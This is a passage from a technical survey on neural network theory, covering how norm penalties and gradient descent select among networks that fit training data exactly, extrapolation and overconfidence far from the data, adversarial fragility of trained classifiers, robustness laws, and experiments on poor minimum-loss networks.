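A developer does need to know that training found one of them. Hanin does not study the training process, and considers it plausible but not obvious that gradient descent would find one if the penalty were gradually reduced to zero.

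### Penalties that leave one solution

Two of the smallest-weight networks in the example are

ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2) and 2·ReLU(x − 1.5).

Both change the slope by 2 in total, but their outputs at x = 1.5 are 0.5 and 0. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, show that including the biases in the penalty removes this freedom. To put its corner at x, a unit with incoming weight w needs a bias of −w·x, so corners far from zero need large biases. The cost of a function f becomes

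∫ √(1 + x²)·|f''(x)| dx,

which for a ReLU network is a sum over its corners, each slope change multiplied by √(1 + x²). The first network costs √2 + √5 ≈ 3.65 and the second 2·√3.25 ≈ 3.61, so the penalty favours the second.

Boursier and Flammarion prove that for any dataset, exactly one function fits the data with the smallest penalty on the weights and biases. The parameters can still differ, but every run that reaches the minimum gives the same output on every input, regardless of seed. The function also has the fewest corners possible for an exact fit, as long as the data contain no run of six or more points that all bend the same way. In their experiments with networks of 200 hidden units, penalizing the biases produced a function with two corners, the fewest that could fit the data, while leaving the biases out of the penalty produced scattered unit corners and a visible extra corner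 in the function.

Another way to single out a solution is to penalize each unit by |a·w|^p, with p between 0 and 1. For p = 0.5, two slope changes of 1 have a total penalty of 2, and one slope change of 2 has a penalty of 1.41, so merging corners lowers the penalty. Nakhleh and Nowak (2025) prove in *Global Minimizers of ℓ^p-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* that, with one input, the solution with the smallest total penalty never needs more than N − 2 units for N examples. Unless the data has special symmetries, this solution is unique for all but finitely many values of p. It is also one of Hanin's smallest-weight networks, so the same limit on slope applies.

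If p is below a threshold that depends on the data, the solution uses the fewest units of any exact fit. Minimizing the number of units alone would not limit the slope changes, since some of the sparsest exact fits have arbitrarily large ones. With several inputs, Nakhleh and Nowak prove that a small enough p still gives the fewest nonzero parameters, but not that the solution is unique. They also have no efficient way to calculate the threshold.

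Even a unique solution can have extreme outputs. Suppose the inputs are 0, 0.01, 1 and 1.01, with targets 1, 0, 0 and 1. The straight lines joining neighbouring points have slopes −100, 0 and 100. Both kinds of penalty select a function that continues at slope −100 after the second point, turns at x = 0.505, and then rises at slope 100. Its output at the turn is −49.5, although every target is 0 or 1. Joining the points with straight lines would give 0 there, but that function has two corners, and its penalty under Boursier and Flammarion's definition is 241, compared with 224 for the selected function.

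Noisy data produce close pairs of inputs with different targets. *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Joshi, Vardi and Srebro, 2023) studies the unique solution with penalised biases when the training inputs are random and the targets are noisy. As the dataset grows, the average absolute error stays, with high probability, within a constant factor of the unavoidable error from the noise. But the average squared error grows without limit, because random sampling puts some inputs extremely close together and the function overshoots there in tall spikes. This doesn't happen with evenly spaced inputs. Hanin's limit on slope still holds with noisy data, but the steepest joining line then reflects the noise rather than the true function.

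### Straight lines far from the data

A ReLU network is made of finitely many linear pieces, so along any ray from the origin its output eventually follows a straight line. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that no training examples lie further out to cause another bend. The outermost pieces therefore extend forever.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, prove how quickly a network's predictions approach a straight line as inputs move away from the training data. Their theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained on the squared loss in the NTK regime, which here means infinitely wide networks, random initial weights of a certain scale, and infinitely small steps. In any direction, the difference between the slope and its limiting value shrinks in inverse proportion to distance. In experiments with networks of various depths, widths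 and learning rates, the predictions straightened almost as soon as the inputs left the training range. A straight line fitted to the predictions there always had an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit.

A network that fits x² closely between −3 and 3 has a slope of about 6 at x = 3. If it keeps that slope beyond 3, its output at x = 10 is about 51, but the correct value is 100.

Xu and colleagues show that such a network can recover the true function everywhere if that function is linear. With two inputs, the four examples (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) are enough. A linear model would need only two of them, but a ReLU network can have different slopes on opposite sides of zero. More generally, the result holds as the number of examples grows without limit, provided the training distribution contains inputs in every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much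 larger when one input had been constant during training, as x2 is in the two-weight network.

A straight line with any slope eventually passes every limit, so these networks have no worst-case bound over all inputs. Layer normalisation can change this by rescaling the values inside a network to a fixed mean and spread, so that multiplying a large input by a thousand makes little difference to the later layers. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that a single layer normalisation anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully trained network keeps its expected output on every input within a finite limit, which depends on the training data. Without layer normalisation, some datasets make the expected output unbounded.

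The expectation is an average over random initial weights, so a limit on it is weaker than a limit on each network. For example, outputs of 1,000 and −1,000 average to zero. Ziomek and colleagues also prove that no limit of this kind holds over the whole minimum-loss set, because a network with layer normalisation can have other settings that fit the data equally well and give outputs of any size. Their guarantee therefore depends on both the architecture and the training. In experiments with ordinary networks of two 128-unit layers, the outputs of networks with layer normalisation levelled off soon after the edge of the data, while those of the other networks continued the local trend.

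Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove that a network of tanh or sigmoid units, which level off by themselves, approaches a constant exponentially fast as the input moves away from the training range. This keeps the output finite, but the constant depends on the weights and needn't be close to the right answer. They then combined sub-networks of different depths, which reduced the squared error outside the training range from 1.172 to 0.082 when the target was a sine function but raised it from 0.0018 to 0.0076 when the target was tanh.

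### Confidence far from the data

A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. With two classes, the probability of the leading class is

1/(1 + e^(−g)),

where g is the gap between the two logits. In a ReLU network the logits become straight lines far from the data, and two lines with different slopes move apart forever. If the gap starts at zero and grows by 1 per unit of distance, the confidence is 0.73 at distance 1, 0.993 at distance 5 and 0.99995 at distance 10.

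Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a ReLU network's confidence in some class tends to 1 as almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers. The result holds for any depth and any number of classes, provided that no two classes have logits with the same slopes on any of the network's linear pieces. Hein and colleagues expect practically every trained network to meet this condition. The proof does not depend on how the network was trained, so it applies to both good and bad members of the minimum-loss set.

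High confidence therefore doesn't show that the training data determined the answer. Suppose that the gap is 2·x1 + w2·x2 and that x2 was zero throughout training. Networks with w2 = 1 and w2 = −1 agree on all the training data. At (0, 10), they predict opposite classes, each with a confidence of 0.99995.

Temperature scaling, which here means dividing all the logits by 10 before computing probabilities, doesn't fix the problem. It only moves the confidence of 0.99995 from distance 10 to distance 100. Refusing to answer when confidence is low doesn't help either, because confidence is high on these inputs. Images are a partial exception to the theorem, since pixel values have a fixed range and an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. Even so, Hein and colleagues found noise images on which ordinary classifiers were highly confident.

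One proposed remedy for such cases is to fill half of each training batch with noise images and train the network to assign equal probability to every class on them. A stronger version searches near each noise image for the input that gives the highest confidence and trains on that input instead. This greatly reduced confidence on noise and on images from unrelated datasets, but it gives no guarantee for other inputs.

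Radial basis function networks, an older type, have a guarantee about inputs far from the training data. Such a network adds up bumps centred on the training inputs, each of which fades with distance. Hein and colleagues give a formula for the distance beyond which the network gives all classes almost equal probabilities. In an example with ten classes, the bumps have the form e^(−r²) at distance r, and the output weights differ by at most 10 in total between any two classes. Every input at least 2.16 away from all the training inputs then gets a probability between 9% and 11% for each class.

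In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) get a similar result for ReLU networks by adding an extra class for inputs unlike the training data. The ordinary logits are weighted sums of the values in the last hidden layer, and the extra logit is a weighted sum of the squares of those values, with positive weights. Squares eventually outgrow the values, so in almost every direction the extra class has the largest logit once the input is far enough from the training data.

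The distance at which the extra class overtakes the ordinary ones depends on the weights. If an ordinary logit equals the distance t and the extra logit is 0.01·t², the extra class overtakes it only beyond t = 100. At t = 10 the logits are 10 and 1, and with one more class at 0 the network is still 99.98% confident in the ordinary class. To make the extra class useful nearer the data, Rashid and colleagues train it on a separate collection of unusual inputs, which a developer has to choose. They also note that layer normalisation keeps the logits finite and so stops confidence from tending to 100%, although a gap of 10 between two logits already gives 99.995%.

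### The choice of input features

Developers also select among functions before training starts, by deciding how to present the input to the network. The ninth-order Taylor polynomial of sine,

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880,

stays within 0.0075 of sin x between −π and π. At 2π, where sine is 0, the polynomial is about 11.9, and at 3π it is about 796. A network that has learned sine between −π and π has had almost no evidence against the polynomial.

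Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained two versions of a network with five hidden layers on this range of sine and tested them between π and 3π. One received x, and the other received the pair (sin x, cos x). Both had an average error of 0.3% within the training range. Outside it, the error was 155.9% for the first and 0.3% for the second. The second version receives the same input at x = 2π as at x = 0, so its test inputs all repeat inputs from the training range.

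That advantage depends on the true function being periodic. The second network's error was 99.8% when measured against the polynomial instead. Pretrained models have the same sensitivity. The error of TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables of data, fell from 226.2% to 0.1% when the researchers gave it periodic features without changing its weights.

Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit on what data from the training range can reveal when the targets contain noise. Suppose that two candidate functions differ there by ε on average (as a root mean square), and that there are n examples with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. Any method of choosing between them, including cross-validation and a held-out test, then picks the true one with a probability of at most

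Φ(√n·ε/(2σ))

for at least one of the two, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For sine and its polynomial, ε is about 0.00145. With 100 examples and σ = 0.1 the limit is 53%, hardly better than tossing a coin. Reaching 97.7% takes about 76,000 examples.

Examples from just outside the range are far more informative. At x = 4, a little beyond π, the two functions differ by 0.095, and 18 noisy examples there are enough for the same 97.7%. A developer who can choose where to collect data can therefore use a few measurements slightly outside the usual conditions to rule out functions that would still be plausible after tens of thousands of ordinary measurements.

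A neural network can extrapolate poorly even with the right features. In another experiment, Aguilar and colleagues trained models on x² for inputs between 1 and 2, taking the logarithm of both input and target, which turns the function into a straight line. On inputs between 2 and 10, linear regression had an error of 3.2%, while a neural network with the same features had an error of 83.3% because nothing made it continue the line.

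### Deeper networks, shorter training and real data

Most of these selection theorems are about networks with one hidden layer, and the most precise ones cover only networks with one input. Boursier and Flammarion expect that describing the smallest-weight solutions for several inputs will be very difficult, and Nakhleh and Nowak leave deep networks to future work. Xu and colleagues provide experimental evidence for networks with several layers.

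The theorems about penalties describe the best possible solution, and a training run may end somewhere else. Joshi and colleagues note that even without a penalty, the implicit bias of gradient descent is not well understood for ReLU networks that predict numbers. The theorems about gradient descent mostly describe where it ends up after unlimited time. Jin and Montúfar are a partial exception. They show that after t steps a wide network is close to the function that minimises

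Σ (g(x_j) − y_j)² + (1/(c·t))·∫ (1/ζ(x))·(g''(x) − f₀''(x))² dx,

where the x_j and y_j are the training inputs and targets and c is proportional to the step size. Early in training, the second term dominates and the network stays close to its initial function. Doubling the number of steps halves the weight of that term, so the fit to the data gets closer and any noise in the targets has more influence on the result.

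## Proofs that a network can predict well on average and fail in the worst case

Some of the selection rules in the previous section limit the worst output, as the smallest-weight rule does for networks with one input. For classifiers with many inputs, however, training can select a network that is right on nearly all new inputs but gives a different answer after a small change to almost any of them, even though a more robust network fits the same data.

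An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the network's output wrong. On an image, it can be too slight for a person to notice. A network is robust to changes of size r at an input if no change of that size or smaller alters its answer. Size means Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A change that is small by this measure can still have a large total effect, which an attacker can exploit. For example, adding 0.01 to each of 10,000 numbers is a change of size 1, but it raises their sum by 100.

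### Gradient flow and the margin

Take two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and let the sign of the output f(x) be the network's answer. Each training example then adds log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))) to the loss, which is never zero. But in a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no output bias, doubling every parameter multiplies the output by four and leaves its sign unchanged. If such a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its parameters therefore brings the loss as close to zero as we like. So however small the tolerance, the minimum-loss set contains a scaled-up copy of every network of this kind that classifies the training data correctly.

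Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, start from a theorem that Lyu and Li proved in 2019 and Ji and Telgarsky extended in 2020. Once gradient flow has reached a low enough loss to classify every example correctly, the parameters grow without limit, but their direction settles. It approaches a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions) of the problem

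minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i·f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example,

where θ is the list of parameters. Solving this problem amounts to maximising the margin, which is the smallest value of y_i·f(x_i) over the training examples when ‖θ‖ is fixed. A network can satisfy the first-order conditions without being the best solution, or even the best one nearby. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies the same tendency in two other training methods.

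In a linear classifier, a larger margin puts the training examples further from the boundary between the classes, which makes the classifier more robust. The next example shows that a larger margin doesn't always make a ReLU network more robust.

### A robust network with a smaller margin

Vardi and colleagues compare two networks on a simple dataset. With 10,000 numbers per input, it has 10,000 examples. Example j has 100 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The first 5,000 examples have label +1 and the rest −1. Both networks have one hidden unit per example, and their output is the sum of the first 5,000 units minus the sum of the others. Unit j computes

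ReLU(0.02·x_j − 1) in the first network and ReLU(0.01·x_j) in the second.

Both networks output exactly the correct label, +1 or −1, on every example. In the first, any unit that belongs to another example stays off until its own number rises by 50, so no change smaller than 50 can flip an answer. In the second, those units are all at the threshold of switching on. If an attacker adds 0.04 to each of the last 5,000 numbers of an example labeled +1, the 5,000 matching units each output 0.0004. Together they subtract 2, and the network's output falls from 1 to −1. This change to the input has size only 0.04·√5,000 ≈ 2.8.

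The second network has the larger margin because it needs no biases. If we rescale each unit to minimize the sum of its squared parameters, that sum is about 2 per unit in the first network and 0.02 in the second.

The theorem of Vardi and colleagues covers every network that satisfies the first-order conditions, provided that the data meet three conditions. The inputs all have length √d, where d is the number of numbers in each. Both classes have a fixed share of the examples. And the inputs are nearly perpendicular, so that n examples satisfy

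n ≤ (d + 1)/(3(s + 1)),

where s is the largest inner product, ignoring sign, between any two inputs. Some network with n hidden units then fits the data and tolerates changes of a size proportional to √d, which is the most anyone could hope for. But a change of order √(d/n) flips the answers of every network that gradient flow can end at. For perpendicular inputs, n can be a third of d, and the size of the harmful change then stays the same as d grows. For random inputs, the theorem covers about √d examples, and the harmful change is of order d^(1/4), ignoring logarithms. With d = 10,000, that is 10 compared with 100.

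The proof uses the first-order conditions, under which the weights into each hidden unit are a weighted sum of training inputs. For a unit that raises the output, this sum adds inputs of class +1 and subtracts inputs of class −1. For a unit that lowers the output, the signs are reversed. The attacker adds up all the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, and subtracts a small multiple of this sum from an example of class +1.

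1. Before the change, the output is exactly 1.
2. The change does not increase the input to any unit that raises the output.
3. It increases the input to every unit that lowers the output. Some of these may start below zero, where ReLU hides the increase, but not far below. The first part of the change brings them up to zero, and the rest makes them lower the output by at least 2.

The output is then −1 or less. Each unit moves only slightly, as in the example, but their effects add up.

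Because the attacker's direction depends only on the training data, the same change works on every training example (with its sign reversed for the other class) and on every network that gradient flow can reach, from any seed and at any width. Comparing separately trained networks would therefore not reveal this vulnerability.

Vardi and colleagues also trained networks on datasets much larger than the theorem allows, with up to d^1.5 random examples, or about 31,600 for d = 1,000. A single change much smaller than √d still flipped the answers on all examples whose margin was within 10% of the smallest, which made up at least 92% of the training set. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 hidden units made almost no difference.

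### Accurate on new inputs and still fragile

The theorem does not show that the selected network does well on new inputs. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves that the network can be both accurate and fragile. The data come from k clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular. Each cluster is normally distributed around its centre, and all its members have the same label. The training set needs about k·ln²(d) examples, enough to include some from every cluster.

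If d is large enough, every network that satisfies the first-order conditions has, with high probability, an error rate on new inputs below any chosen level. But adding the same change, of order √(d/k) for k clusters, to each new input flips the network's answer on nearly all of them. Another network, with one hidden unit per cluster, is also accurate and tolerates changes of size up to √d/8. Quadrupling the number of clusters halves the size of the harmful change but doesn't affect the second network's tolerance.

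Frei and colleagues explain the difference with a linear classifier that adds up the evidence for all k centres, with each term signed by its centre's label. A small step towards every centre of the wrong class changes all those terms at once. In the safer network, only one unit is active near a typical input, so only a large step towards another centre has any effect. If the clusters are tight, even copying the nearest training example's label is as accurate as the trained network and much more robust.

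The theorem's conditions on the data are strict. If each input has a million numbers and the cluster centres are exactly perpendicular, a standard deviation of 1 in each number is too large for the theorem to cover even two clusters. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the theorem covers up to 180 clusters.

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) trace the weakness to what the hidden units learn. They prove that gradient descent makes each unit's weights an average of cluster centres instead of a match for one centre. They found the same tendency in experiments on synthetic data and two standard image datasets, and they suggest that more detailed labels could make networks more robust.

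### A change of activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, keep almost the same data but replace ReLU. A hidden unit with incoming weights w now computes

ReLU(w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1).

With p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU unit. For an input of length 1, a larger p multiplies the ordinary output by the cosine of the angle between x and w, raised to the power p − 1. Suppose 100 clusters have perpendicular centres of length 1, with 50 clusters in each class. A unit that points towards the average of one class's centres has a cosine of 1/√50 ≈ 0.14 with each of them, so p = 3 cuts its output to a fiftieth. A unit that points towards a single centre keeps its full output at that centre. During training, the units therefore move towards individual centres.

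For K clusters, a classifier built from the class averages can be fooled by changes of size about 1/√K, which is 0.1 for 100 clusters. A classifier built from the individual centres, with p of at least 2, tolerates changes of nearly √2/2 ≈ 0.71. No accurate classifier can do better, because the centres are √2 apart and a change of √2/2 can move an input to the midpoint between two of them.

In 2024, Min and Vidal proved results about these two classifiers but only conjectured that training would reach them. A year later, they proved the robust half of the conjecture for p > 2 in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025). The theorem assumes squared loss, tight clusters with equal numbers of examples, and tiny starting weights that point clearly towards one centre or another, which random weights in high dimensions do not. It describes the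 network during a window of training time, not as training time goes to infinity. In their experiments, training from random weights still reached the robust classifier.

Networks with four layers or with tanh units were still fragile in the same experiments. The 2024 experiments included networks trained to tell odd digits from even ones on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. These networks became more robust as p increased, and slightly more accurate on unchanged images. But their hidden units did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the improvement.

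The fragility therefore comes from gradient flow combined with a particular activation function, which a developer can change. This makes the negative theorems less general, but their main lesson still holds for ordinary ReLU networks, where training can fail to reach a safer minimum-loss network even when one exists.

### A lower limit on the slope of every close fit

Some limits apply to every network that fits its data, however a developer finds it. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider n examples with d numbers per input, targets between −1 and 1, and networks with p parameters. The targets contain noise with variance σ². If a network's average squared training error is below σ² by an amount ε, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

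(ε/σ)·√(nd/p),

ignoring logarithmic factors. For an exact fit, ε/σ equals σ.

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million. For a network with 470,000 parameters, √(nd/p) is 10. If the targets had noise with σ = 0.5 and the unstated constant were 1, the Lipschitz constant of an exact fit would be at least 5. The output could then cross its whole range of 2 within a distance of 0.4. With inputs of length about 1, a new input is usually further than that from every training example, so the Lipschitz bound from the earlier section would not narrow down the network's output there. With 47 million parameters, the lower limit on the Lipschitz constant falls to 0.5.

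The proof starts with a single function of Lipschitz constant L. In high dimensions, such a function gives almost the same output on almost all random inputs. The formal condition, called isoperimetry, is that the output differs from its mean by t or more with probability at most

2·e^(−d·t²/(2cL²)),

where c is a constant that depends on the input distribution. For d = 1,000, c = 1, L = 2 and t = 1, that is about 10⁻⁵⁴. A function this flat has little chance of matching random labels on n examples, roughly e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can compute about e^p substantially different functions, ignoring logarithms. For at least one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², which means that L must be at least about √(nd/p).

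The law requires noise, because without it a smooth true function could fit the data exactly with a small slope. It also requires parameters of limited size and inputs that satisfy isoperimetry, such as random points on a sphere or mixtures of such distributions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the isoperimetry condition and gives a weaker limit of order √(n/p) for any bounded data. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), Das and colleagues have extended laws of this kind to common classification losses.

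It is uncertain how well the law describes real data. Bubeck and Sellke compare it with earlier experiments on MNIST, though they call the comparison highly speculative. In those experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. Real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. If that smaller number, the effective dimension, is between 15 and 150, the law requires 1 to 10 million parameters.

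The law gives the minimum size a network needs to have a gentle slope, but a network of that size may still have a steep one. A sum of smooth bumps, one per example, uses n(d + 1) parameters and has a slope that does not grow with n or d, so the law is close to the best possible. The results of Frei and colleagues hold at every width, so training can still select a fragile network however many parameters it has.

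A small average slope does not prevent worst-case failures either. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. Such a function is almost flat at nearly every input and steep in a few places, like the networks with narrow bumps in an earlier section.

### The cost of fitting noise exactly

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, measure the error itself instead of the slope. An attacker may move each new input x by up to r, and the error is the average over x of

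max (f(x′) − f*(x))² over all x′ within r of x,

where f* is the true function. They work out the smallest error that any method can guarantee for all true functions of a given smoothness, first without restrictions and then for methods that must fit the training data. With r = 0, an exact fit costs nothing extra in the order of the error. With r above zero, it adds a term that comes from the noise in the targets.

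The good exact fits of Mücke and Steinwart predict well on average because they jump to the noisy targets only inside tiny boxes around the training examples, where an ordinary new input almost never lands. But an attacker can deliberately move an input into a box, and will choose the one with the largest error.

About n·r^d examples lie within reach of a typical input, up to a constant factor. Suppose each input consists of two numbers between 0 and 1, and the attacker can change each number by up to 0.01. The attacker can then reach a square of side 0.02, which contains on average 0.4 examples out of 1,000, or 40 out of 100,000. With normally distributed noise, the worst of 40 targets is typically off by about 2.4 standard deviations. For a fixed r, more data therefore makes an exact fit less robust. Once n·r^d exceeds a multiple of log n, the worst-case error of an exact fit grows like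 log(n·r^d), and eventually even a function that outputs zero everywhere does better.

This holds for any architecture, and for fits that miss each target by up to a fixed multiple of σ, so a training loss slightly above zero does not avoid it. If a method is allowed to miss each target by a large enough multiple of √(log n), the extra error disappears, because the method no longer has to fit the noise.

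Peng and Yang tested several methods on 80 noisy examples of the function x³ − x, comparing squared errors without an attack and with an attack of r = 0.05. The attack raised the median error of an ordinary smoothing method from 0.072 to 0.158, and that of a version that passes through every example from 0.093 to 0.827. The smallest-weight ReLU network, like those in the previous section, had an error of 0.823 even without an attack, and 2.639 with one.

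### Smooth fits and crowded data

Bubeck and Sellke's construction shows that a large enough network can fit noisy data with a gentle slope, while Peng and Yang prove that no exact fit is as robust as the best method that may miss its targets. These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of data. When inputs have many dimensions and the number of examples is moderate, random inputs lie far apart, so the network's output can change gradually from one noisy target to the next. Peng and Yang instead keep the dimension fixed and let the number of examples grow. Neighbouring examples then get closer together while their noise stays the same size, so any exact fit must become steeper.

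Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound that connects the two cases. Any function that exactly fits noisy data in a bounded space, regardless of its type or number of parameters, has a Lipschitz constant of at least order n^(1/d), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of input dimensions. For 60,000 examples, n^(1/d) is about 245 for inputs with two dimensions and 1.01 for inputs with 784, so the bound hardly matters in high dimensions.

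Both effects come from fitting the noise, so neither bound applies directly to a model that stops training before it fits the noise. Bubeck and Sellke mention stopping training at the noise level as a way to avoid their law. The loss of large language models probably stays above that level in their main training, since they can't store most of their data, but fine-tuning on a small dataset may take it below. The theorems about gradient flow don't require noise, and the networks they describe are fragile even on cleanly separated clusters.

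### Guarantees for stylised data and for real networks

In the setting of Frei and colleagues, a developer would see a training loss near zero and almost no errors on a test sample, yet for nearly every test input, some small change would make the network misclassify it. Low training loss and low test error therefore don't guarantee correct outputs on slightly changed inputs, even if the developer knows that the network was trained by gradient flow. A guarantee would require some further fact about the network or its training.

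Min and Vidal prove a guarantee in this sense for their own data. For a new input from one of the clusters, changes of up to nearly 0.71 don't flip the trained network's answer, except with a small probability that their theorem bounds. The guarantee depends on knowing that the data consist of tight, perpendicular clusters, and nobody has a comparable description of photographs or text. It also doesn't cover inputs far from every cluster.

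The negative theorems cover networks with one hidden layer, trained for unlimited time, on data with few or no strong correlations between examples or clusters, so they do not prove that any particular network in use is fragile. They do suggest a test for two-class problems that takes little compute: add up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, and move test inputs along the result. If a small move flips an answer, that proves the network is not robust at that input. Even if no answer flips, other directions may still be harmful, and ruling them all out takes the exact calculations described in a later section.

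## Experiments that build poor minimum-loss networks and estimate how common they are

The proofs in the earlier sections either construct bad exact fits by hand or describe which fits training selects in small networks on simple data. For deep image classifiers, the evidence comes from experiments. Some experiments steer ordinary training towards a bad exact fit. Others estimate how much of the minimum-loss set is bad, because training may never find bad fits that occupy only a tiny fraction of parameter space.

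### Pretraining on random labels

In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) trained image classifiers that fit their training data exactly but did badly on new images. Their two-stage method used only stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which calculates each step from a small random batch of examples.

1. Make several copies of every training image, blank out a random set of pixels in each copy, and give each copy a random label. Train a network from random weights until it fits these labels.
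2. Continue training the same network on the original images with their correct labels, until it fits those too.

The first stage uses no correct labels, so it needs no knowledge of the task that the network will learn in the second.

Liu and colleagues trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. The network classified every training image correctly with or without pretraining on random labels. Its test accuracy was 84.8% after ordinary training but only 56.0% with the pretraining. Across four architectures and four datasets, pretraining on random labels lowered test accuracy by up to 40 percentage points. The poor networks were also easier to fool with small changes to their inputs.

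A perfect fit reached by SGD therefore doesn't guarantee even good average accuracy. However, the method mostly stops working when the second stage adds some common techniques to plain SGD. With data augmentation (randomly cropped and flipped copies of the training images) and a penalty on large weights, ResNet18 reached 94.7% after an ordinary start and 94.2% after pretraining on random labels. With the weight penalty alone, the figures were 87.4% and 83.2%.

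Momentum, which makes each step continue partly in the direction of earlier steps, almost closed the gap by itself, with 89.2% and 89.0%. It changes only which member of the minimum-loss set training reaches, whereas augmentation and penalties change the set itself. Augmentation adds training examples, which rules out some exact fits, and a penalty raises the training objective more for some fits than for others.

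### How far the weights moved

Liu and colleagues measured the distance from a starting point W₁ to a final network W₂ as

‖W₁ − W₂‖ / ‖W₂‖,

the length of the change in weights divided by the length of the final weights. Going from random weights to a fit of the random labels, ResNet18 moved 0.87 on CIFAR-10. Switching to the correct labels then moved it only 0.21 further. Plain SGD repaired the network just enough to fit the new labels and left most of it as it was, much as it leaves w2 at its starting value in the two-weight network.

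The poor network also ended up closer to the random starting weights, at a distance of 0.88, than a network trained on the correct labels from the start, at 0.95. Poor networks that fit the training data exactly are therefore not confined to remote parts of parameter space.

When training used augmentation, a weight penalty and momentum, the distance from the random-label network to the final one was 12.4. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the network escaped its bad start. But the distance is hard to interpret because the formula divides by the length of the final weight vector, which a weight penalty shrinks. Just shrinking every weight to a thirteenth of its value would give a distance of 12. The recovery in test accuracy is better evidence that the network escaped.

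Fine-tuning also starts from a network trained on something else, so the experiment suggests that it can fit its examples perfectly and still keep much of the earlier network's behaviour. Liu and colleagues did not test this on language models.

### The volume hypothesis

Few developers pretrain on random labels, and ordinary training usually produces networks that do well on test images. According to the volume hypothesis, this success occurs because parameter settings that predict well fill much more of the minimum-loss set than settings that predict badly, so almost any method that reaches the set will land on a good one. Volume here usually means probability under the random distribution from which training draws its starting weights.

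If the hypothesis is right, the choice of training method should matter little. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2020) reports a test of 13 methods, two of which did not use gradients. All 13 produced networks that did far better on new data than a linear model. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues trained networks using only gradient-free methods. The simplest, guess and check, draws random weights until a network fits the training data. With few training examples, Chiang and colleagues found test accuracy comparable to that of SGD.

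Guess and check is practical only for tiny datasets. If random networks label images from two classes as if by tossing a coin, on average one in 65,536 fits 16 images, and one in about 4.3 billion fits 32.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, also cite evidence from Mingard and colleagues, published in 2021, that SGD approximately samples functions in the way that Bayesian statistics would. In its strongest form, this means that training reaches a parameter setting θ with a probability density proportional to

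ρ(θ)·e^(−L(θ)),

where ρ is the density of the starting weights and L the training loss. Among settings with equal loss, only the starting distribution would then matter. Scherlis and Belrose think that this is probably false for real networks, because training concentrates the weights much faster in some directions than in others. They find a weaker version more plausible, in which the probability of reaching a whole low-loss region is proportional to the region's size, but its distribution within the region can be different.

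### Why bad fits become rare

Martinetz and Martinetz (2022), in *Do highly over-parameterized neural networks generalize since bad solutions are rare?*, give a mathematical reason to expect good networks to dominate. A classifier that is wrong on a fraction E of all inputs labels n randomly drawn examples correctly with probability

(1 − E)^n.

As n grows, the share of parameter settings with error rate E that fit all n training examples shrinks, and it shrinks faster when E is larger. Suppose 1% of all parameter settings are good, meaning they are wrong on 5% of inputs, and the other 99% are bad, meaning they are wrong on half. On average, 60% of the good settings and 0.1% of the bad ones fit ten examples, so bad settings make up about 14% of those that fit. With 20 examples, they make up about 0.03%.

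The general theorem defines a setting as bad if its error is at least ε above the lowest error that any setting achieves. If g is the share of all settings with an error within ε/2 of the lowest, then the average volume of bad exact fits, divided by the average volume of all exact fits, is at most

(1/g)·e^(−εn/2).

With ε = 0.2 and g equal to one in a million, this limit takes 139 examples to drop below 1, but at 200 examples it is already 0.2%. It does not depend directly on the number of parameters, so a larger network has a weaker limit only if good settings make up a smaller share of its parameter space.

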